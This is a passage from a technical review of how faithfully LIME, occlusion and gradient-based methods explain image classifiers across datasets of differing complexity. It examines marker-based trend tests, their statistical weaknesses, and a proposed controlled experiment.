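which is 1 when one series is a rising linear function of the other, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when one falls linearly as the other rises. He and colleagues count values above 0.7 as large and give the three tests equal weight. In their example of the second test, Integrated Gradients scored 0.95 and Saliency −0.88, because Saliency's coverage of the marker fell as more of it appeared.

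The first two tests assume that the network has learned the marker. After training, marked images fooled the network 100% of the time on MNIST and 99.6% on CIFAR-10, but 92.1% on Tiny ImageNet, so the assumption is weakest for the largest images. The third test assumes that a large change in the loss reflects a large change in what the network relies on, but a network could also lower its loss by becoming more confident about the same features.

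The network trains on the marked images used in the trend tests, so they are not out-of-distribution in the way that half-deleted images are. However, LIME and occlusion still give the network unnatural images, because they explain each image by hiding parts of it.

He et al. checked the tests against a network with a known flaw. They trained it on aeroplanes pasted onto coasts and cats pasted into bedrooms, and it learned to rely mainly on the background. Its accuracy was 90.10% on backgrounds alone but only 58.45% on objects alone. A smoothed variant of Integrated Gradients scored better than the original on the trend tests, and its maps also matched the background more closely (structural similarity of 0.81 against 0.25). This supports the trend tests, but it covers only one network and two methods, neither of them LIME or occlusion.

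### Objections to the trend tests

An explanation can have a high correlation even when its map is wrong. Suppose the probability of the marker's class rises steadily from 0 to 1 while the explanation's coverage of the marker rises steadily from 1% to 3%. The correlation is 1, although the explanation misses at least 97% of the marker at every step. An explanation that covered the whole marker throughout would have no defined correlation, because its coverage would never change.

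The series are also short, since He and colleagues used only 5 to 11 saved networks for the first test on these datasets. With five pairs of unrelated random numbers, the correlation exceeds 0.8 about one time in twenty. Averaging over many images helps less than it might, because every image goes through the same few networks. They also varied the spacing of the saved networks between datasets, partly to give the known trend the expected shape, and replaced networks that deviated strongly from it. They report that such outliers were rare.

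The marker may favour occlusion. It is a single bright square that determines the prediction on its own, so hiding it with one window reveals its effect. A single marker also never creates the either-or situation in which occlusion fails. He and colleagues found similar results with other patterns and with several squares at once, but these markers were also simple shapes in fixed positions.

The marker also shrinks relative to the image, from 1.6% of the area at 32 × 32 pixels to 0.13% at 224 × 224. On the larger images, the top 10% of the explanation covers 78 times the marker's area, so a map can cover the marker completely and still highlight thousands of irrelevant pixels. If one of LIME's regions contains the whole marker, LIME's coverage can only be none or all of it, whereas the probability may rise smoothly.

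Region-based methods did better in a test with a different kind of patch. Gevaert and colleagues placed adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to change a network's prediction, on 224 × 224 images and measured how well each map's top pixels overlapped the patch. They counted only as many top pixels as the patch contained, so a map scored lower if it highlighted anything else. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP significantly outperformed the other methods. However, KernelSHAP did poorly in the trend tests on Tiny ImageNet, so how well region-based methods score depends on the patch and the scoring rule.

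Other researchers question whether planted patterns reliably show which pixels an explanation should highlight. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) argues that earlier tests of this kind did not define those pixels rigorously enough, and proposes a stricter version. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) avoids planted patterns by arranging several images in a grid and disconnecting parts of the grid from the output. Any importance a method gives to a disconnected image must be wrong.

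The third test needs no marker, but its score depends on the explanation's stability as well as its faithfulness. LIME draws new random samples for each saved network, so its top pixels keep changing even after the network has settled, which lowers the correlation. Running LIME with more samples would show how much of a low score comes from sampling error. An explanation that was wrong in the same way throughout could still score well if it changed at the right times.

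### Newer measures

Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, revised the deletion test for explanations that describe the effect of small changes to the input. Ordinary deletion gave the gradient of a linear model a score only slightly better than random, although the gradient describes such a model exactly. Their measure takes the change in the score at each step of deletion and multiplies it by two signs:

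$$DPC_t=\operatorname{sign}(a_i)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\Delta x_i)\cdot\Delta f_t ,$$

where $a_i$ is the importance of pixel i, $\Delta x_i$ the change in its value and $\Delta f_t$ the change in the score. The product is positive when the score moves in the direction that the explanation predicts.

Directed Prediction Change involves no random sampling and needed 40 forward passes per image, compared with 640 for infidelity, an established alternative. Iselborn and colleagues evaluated 4,744 explanations and settings on a financial table with 20 features and on 224 × 224 photographs of skin lesions. They included LIME but not occlusion, and used only one image size. They report that the measure is less accurate on data with many features, such as images. One likely reason is that each of the 20 steps on a 224 × 224 image changes about 2,500 pixels, some upwards and some downwards, and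 the measure adds them together before taking the sign. Each step on a 32 × 32 image would change only about 51 pixels, so the measure itself may become less reliable as images grow.

Directed Prediction Change also fits region-based explanations poorly. A positive LIME coefficient means that showing the region raises the score, not that brightening its pixels would. If a classifier recognises a dog by its dark eye, filling the eye with a lighter colour lowers the score. LIME correctly gives the eye a positive coefficient, but Directed Prediction Change counts this as an error because the pixel values rose while the score fell. The ordinary deletion test suits LIME and occlusion better, despite its sensitivity to shape and fill.

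In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) used MNIST images, CIFAR-10 images and chest X-rays. For each image, they trained a generative network to produce similar images with a similar classifier output, and measured how much the explanations differed. This tests robustness, so a method that highlighted the same wrong pixels every time would pass at any image size.

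## What was found on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and larger image datasets

The main evidence that complex data make LIME less faithful comes from the three trend tests, which check whether explanations change in step with a known change in the network or the image. He and colleagues applied them to ten explanation methods, using a ResNet18 trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet. They concluded that LIME and KernelSHAP lose faithfulness as the data become more complex, while occlusion keeps it. LIME's scores fell far behind on Tiny ImageNet, but the experiment cannot show whether image size, number of channels or number of classes caused this.

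### Scores on the three datasets

He and colleagues report average correlations of 0.75 for occlusion on MNIST, 0.71 for occlusion on CIFAR-10 and 0.51 for LIME on CIFAR-10. The scores printed with their plots average 0.75, 0.69 and 0.52 respectively. The table uses the printed scores throughout so that its entries are comparable.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
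| LIME | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Average of the other seven methods | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

The other seven methods all use gradients or other internal values of the network. He and colleagues list occlusion among the three best methods on MNIST, but by these averages it ranks sixth of ten, just behind LIME.

LIME's score fell by 0.24 from MNIST to CIFAR-10, although the input size and the number of classes stayed the same. It fell by only 0.05 from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet, which had 49 times as many pixels per image and 20 times as many classes. Judging by these numbers alone, input size and class count seem to matter little.

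All ten methods scored lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so something about the CIFAR-10 experiment lowered every method's score. On Tiny ImageNet, eight of the ten recovered, and only LIME and KernelSHAP fell further. LIME scored slightly above the average of the seven gradient-based methods on CIFAR-10, but 0.37 below it on Tiny ImageNet. This comparison is more informative than LIME's own decline because it accounts for whatever made the CIFAR-10 tests harder for every method.

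The results also differ between the three tests.

| Dataset | Method | Marker learned gradually | Marker shown in part | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Occlusion | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| MNIST | LIME | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | Occlusion | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | LIME | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Occlusion | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LIME | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

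When the network learned the marker gradually, LIME did slightly better on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. More than half of LIME's total deficit against occlusion on Tiny ImageNet came from the ordinary-training test, which has no marker.

### Why LIME and KernelSHAP fell behind

He et al. attribute LIME's decline to larger errors in sampling the perturbed images and in approximating a network trained on complex data. Occlusion avoids both errors because it scans the whole image and fits no surrogate. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the two errors separately. They varied LIME's number of samples and regions only on CIFAR-10, so they did not test whether more samples would close the gap on Tiny ImageNet.

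LIME and KernelSHAP had the two lowest scores in the ordinary-training test on all three datasets, including MNIST. Sampling error probably explains part of this result, because random changes in an explanation lower its score in this test.

This explanation is less convincing for the marker tests. Suppose showing the region with the marker raises the probability of its class by 0.9, and the surrogate's misfit σ is 0.3. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.02, so the region's coefficient is more than 40 standard errors above zero. LIME should easily find a marker that the model has fully learned, even with hundreds of regions.

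LIME could also score badly for finding the marker too soon. Suppose He and colleagues reveal the marker in ten equal steps, the probability rises by the same amount each time, and the whole marker lies in one region. LIME's coverage of the marker then jumps from 0 to 100% in a single step. The correlation is 0.52 if LIME finds the marker at the second step, but 0.87 if it misses the marker until the sixth. Averaging over images would smooth these jumps, but a score of 0.40 still does not show that LIME failed to find the marker.

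Two other possible causes follow from how LIME works. Its samples hide about half of the image, and a network with 200 classes may react to such images differently than a network with ten. LIME's regions may also have been much larger than the marker. Running LIME on Tiny ImageNet with 10,000 samples and with smaller regions would help distinguish these causes.

### What else changed between the datasets

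Going from MNIST's one channel to CIFAR-10's three adds no coefficients to LIME's regression, so LIME's lower score on CIFAR-10 is probably due to differences in the images, the network or the tests.

He and colleagues trained for five epochs (passes through the training data) on MNIST, 200 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on Tiny ImageNet. For the ordinary-training test, they saved networks every 150 batches on MNIST, every 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and every epoch on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, most of the learning may have happened in the first 20 epochs, so the saved networks would show one large change followed by many small ones. A correlation calculated from such a series depends heavily on its first point. This could explain why no method scored above 0.60 in this test on CIFAR-10, while eight scored 0.79 or more on Tiny ImageNet. He and colleagues state that other spacings give similar results as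 long as the known trend has the expected shape.

Tiny ImageNet inputs had 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 inputs, but they were enlarged from 64 × 64 originals, so only a fourfold increase could add detail. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about sharp 224 × 224 photographs. The network was also much less accurate on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

The size of the Tiny ImageNet marker is also uncertain, because He and colleagues describe it as an 8 × 8 square but do not say whether they added it before or after enlarging the images. The table shows why this matters for LIME, using an image divided into 70 regions of equal area.

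| When the 8 × 8 marker was added | Size in the final image | Share of the image | Average region ÷ marker area |
|---|---|---|---|
| after enlargement | 8 × 8 | 0.13% | 11 |
| before enlargement | 28 × 28 | 1.6% | 0.9 |

If the marker was added afterwards, LIME could highlight it only together with a much larger part of the image. If it was added before, it had the same relative size as on CIFAR-10, so large regions would not explain LIME's lower score.

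Changing the marker on a single dataset can affect LIME more than changing the dataset. In the gradual-marker test on CIFAR-10, LIME scored 0.64 with the standard square, 0.36 with a different pattern and 0.68 with several squares. Occlusion scored 0.93, 0.92 and 0.80 on the same markers. Scores also varied when the test was repeated. He and colleagues reported results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the standard marker in two comparisons. LIME scored 0.64 in one and 0.57 in the other, and occlusion scored 0.93 and 0.84. A difference of 0.05 between two datasets could therefore come from repeating the experiment.

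The network may also respond to patterns other than the one the researchers planted. *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* argues that this makes existing marker-based tests unreliable, since the marker's pixels then don't fully account for what triggers the prediction. The paper's remedy is to search during training for the strongest alternative pattern and reduce its effect. He and colleagues partly address the problem by choosing simple square markers that existing defences can reconstruct from the trained network.

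Occlusion's advantage did not extend to every kind of complex data. Another test by He and colleagues used a network that labels each pixel of a COCO photograph with one of 20 object categories. The marker was a 40 × 40 square on television sets. Occlusion averaged 0.42, LIME 0.28 and Integrated Gradients 0.68. In the gradual-marker test, occlusion scored −0.002, but no method exceeded 0.38, and the recorded probability rose only from about 0.62 to 0.71, so there was little trend to follow. On film reviews and program code, methods that treat the model as a black box generally did worse than gradient-based ones. The claim that occlusion stays faithful on complex data rests mainly on classifiers of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet images.

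### How much the network matters

He and colleagues also compared four networks on CIFAR-10, which keeps the image size, channels and classes fixed. They concluded that network complexity, measured by parameter count, affects faithfulness less than data complexity does. The last two columns average the three trend tests.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
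| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 94.7% | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | 7.0 million | 95.2% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 94.8% | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 94.5% | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Occlusion scored 0.13 to 0.17 higher than LIME on all four networks. Neither method got worse as the number of parameters increased, and both did best on the largest network. LIME's scores span 0.13 across the networks and 0.29 across the datasets, which agrees with He and colleagues' conclusion. For occlusion, the two ranges are nearly the same, at 0.10 and 0.11. LIME's scores varied more across the four networks than between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

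In a different experiment, Garreau and Mardaoui found that the network had a stronger effect. They compared LIME with Integrated Gradients, which averages the network's gradients along a straight path from a replacement image to the original. They used LIME's replacement image, which fills each region with its mean colour. They summed the Integrated Gradients values over each LIME region, then calculated the Jaccard index between the two methods' five highest-ranked regions. Each row below is an average over 1,000 images.

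| Images | Network | Layers | Accuracy | Top-five index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | one hidden layer | 1 | 35% | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | VGG-like | 4 | 67% | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | VGG-like | 8 | 69% | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | VGG-like | 12 | 70% | 0.71 |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 | MobileNetV2 | 88 | 90% | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 | DenseNet121 | 121 | 92% | 0.42 |
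| ImageNet, 299 × 299 | InceptionV3 | 159 | 94% | 0.35 |

An index of 0.71 means the lists share about four of their five regions, and 0.35 means they share between two and three. Two random lists of five from 60 regions would score about 0.05.

The index fell from 0.71 for the 12-layer network to 0.43 for MobileNetV2. The difference in image size may not be the cause, because the index fell by the same amount on CIFAR-10 alone as the networks went from one layer to 12. Garreau and Mardaoui link the weaker agreement to more complex models. The number of parameters cannot explain the fall on CIFAR-10, because the 12-layer network had about half as many as the four-layer one. A more likely reason is that the deeper networks were less linear. When a model is exactly linear, LIME and the summed gradients give the same coefficients, apart from a small difference caused by the ridge penalty.

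This need not contradict the small differences between He and colleagues' four networks, which were all deep, convolutional and about 95% accurate. Going from one layer to 12 changes a network's behaviour much more than replacing one modern architecture with another.

The overlap does not measure faithfulness, since LIME and Integrated Gradients describe different changes to the image and either could be misleading. Garreau and Mardaoui say they did not evaluate the summed gradients as an explanation method. LIME's sampling noise also limits the index, because even two runs of LIME would not produce identical lists. Comparing two such runs on each network would show how much of the fall comes from this noise.

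### Rankings at a fixed image size

Comparisons over more datasets have found no consistent ranking of methods. Gevaert and colleagues tested eight datasets and concluded that results on one do not necessarily carry over to another. Even a sanity check that tests whether explanations change when the network's parameters are randomised gave different results on different datasets. Gevaert and colleagues used logits instead of probabilities, so the variation cannot be explained by the direct effect of class count on softmax outputs. They recommend repeating the evaluation for each application.

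The choice of measure can matter just as much. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, the ranks of occlusion and LIME varied widely from one measure to another. Averaging over datasets can hide these differences, particularly if the measures favour different shapes of heat map.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) tested 11 methods, including occlusion but not LIME, on ImageNet and ten datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. It held input size constant at 224 × 224 pixels, enlarging images where necessary. The three networks were ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), ViT-Base (a vision transformer) and CLIP (a transformer trained to match images with text). The table gives occlusion's average rank over six measures, where 1 is the best possible.

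| Network | ImageNet | CT | Eye scans | Microscopy | Skin | Ultrasound | Overall place of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.00 | 6.67 | 5.50 | 4.22 | 4.50 | 4.83 | 3rd |
| ViT-Base | 6.17 | 6.67 | 4.67 | 4.50 | 5.50 | 4.33 | 3rd |
| CLIP | 5.33 | 4.44 | 4.83 | 4.44 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 1st |

Occlusion's overall rank was fairly steady across the three networks, while the ranks of some other methods changed much more, even though the images and their size were the same. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked first on ResNet-50 but tenth on ViT-Base. The published ranking for ViT-Base skips second and third place, so it lists occlusion as fifth and SmoothGrad as 11th.

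Occlusion's results on individual measures varied much more. On the same ViT-Base network and ImageNet photographs, it tied for second among 11 methods when Kowsar and colleagues restored the most important regions of a blurred image and measured how well the network's confidence recovered, but it came last when they deleted pixels in order of importance.

Some of the published numbers need caution:

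- The supplementary tables give occlusion worse average ranks on ImageNet than the main table does: 5.33, 7.17 and 6.83 for the three networks.
- Two of the six measures have identical values throughout those tables, so the average counts one result twice.
- On a set of kidney tissue images, occlusion and an unrelated gradient method have the same insertion score (0.082), the same deletion score (0.041) and zero sensitivity to noise. This would happen if both had produced blank maps.

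Occlusion's sensitivity was zero on ResNet-50 but far from zero on the two transformers. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the ResNet-50 result to occlusion's deterministic window, but the window is equally deterministic on the transformers.

Raw scores are also hard to compare when the number of classes differs. When parts of the image were deleted in the order occlusion ranked them, ResNet-50's average probability was 0.073 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.913 on breast ultrasound scans with two classes. With two classes, even a blank scan can get a high probability, so a high value after deletion does not prove the explanation was poor. The images and trained weights also differed, so the class count may not account for the whole gap.

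### Different datasets with the same H, W, C and K

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested LIME and three other methods on CIFAR-10, COCO and ImageNet, using about 70,000 images and four networks. They measured robustness (which they call stability) by how much an explanation changes when the image changes. The changes were a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, brighter lighting, random noise and JPEG compression. They compared explanations only if the predicted class stayed the same, because an explanation should change when the prediction does.

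The CIFAR-10 experiments used pictures enlarged to 224 × 224 and networks that kept their original 1,000 ImageNet classes, so they matched the ImageNet experiments in input size, channel count and class count. Even so, the prediction stayed the same after the changes in 63.3% of cases on ImageNet and 11.5% on CIFAR-10. Those three measures of complexity therefore cannot explain the difference. One possible cause is that the enlarged thumbnails were blurry, unlike the photographs on which the networks were trained.

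But the exact percentages are doubtful. A second table gives the highest survival rate for each change across all networks and datasets: 88.1% for rotation, 0.6% for the shift, 9.0% for brightness, 94.4% for noise and 11.7% for compression. These maximums average 40.8%, so no dataset could average 63.3% over all five changes.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found that Grad-CAM was the most robust method on all three datasets, and that rotations and shifts disrupted explanations more than changes in lighting did. Their scoring may disadvantage LIME because it compares the maps pixel by pixel. If the object moves by 20 pixels, an explanation that correctly follows it loses points, and a coarse Grad-CAM map would lose fewer than a LIME map.

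One of the three measures compares only the 100 highest of the map's 150,528 values. With about 100 regions per image, each region contains about 1,500 values, and LIME gives them all the same score. The top 100 therefore come from a single region, and which of that region's values are included depends on how the software breaks ties.

### An experiment that changes one property at a time

The cleanest test of input size would leave the classifier's behaviour unchanged. Take a network f trained on 32 × 32 images, enlarge each image by turning every pixel into a 7 × 7 block, and add a first step A that averages each block:

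$$f_{224}(x)=f_{32}(A(x)).$$

The new classifier accepts 224 × 224 images and gives each one the same score as its small original. If LIME uses the same regions, enlarged, and the same random seed, its coefficients must be the same. Occlusion must give the same scores if its window and stride grow sevenfold. Any difference under default settings would therefore come from the segmentation or the window. For example, an occlusion window kept at 4 × 4 pixels could fall within the block that represents one original pixel and hide less than a third of it.

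The same approach works for channels. Copying a greyscale image into three channels and averaging them before the network raises C from 1 to 3 without adding information. Recalculating the softmax over a subset of the logits, as described earlier, likewise varies the number of classes.

These tests isolate the direct effects, but a network trained on larger or more varied images may also learn different features, and measuring that requires training new networks. One design would use the same collection of sharp photographs at 32 × 32 or 224 × 224 pixels, in grey or colour, with ten or 100 classes. Training five networks for each of the eight combinations, 40 in total, would show how much results vary between repeats. Training another group on 32 × 32 photographs enlarged to 224 × 224 would separate the effect of more pixels from the effect of more detail.

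Several other things would have to stay the same:

- **Images.** Every network explains the same 200 photographs, all of which it classifies correctly, and the analysis compares predictions with similar confidence.
- **Settings.** LIME uses the same region outlines at both sizes, and occlusion's window covers the same share of the image.
- **Training data.** Adding classes changes either the total number of training images or the number per class, so the class comparison needs a version with each held constant.

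With 12 regions per image, researchers could run all 4,096 combinations and calculate LIME's coefficients without sampling error. They could then measure the sampling error of ordinary LIME by comparing these coefficients with those from ten runs of 1,000 samples each, and measure the surrogate's misfit from its remaining errors on the 4,096 images. Including 226 passes per image for occlusion, the 40 networks would need about 115 million forward passes. That would take about 230 hours on one GPU at 500,000 passes an hour, the rate in the example that Nakandala and colleagues cite.

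If LIME's sampling error grew with image size even though the regions stayed the same, the larger networks must have learned stronger interactions between regions. If it grew only under the default segmentation, the cause would be the number or shape of the regions, and users could fix it by changing a setting.
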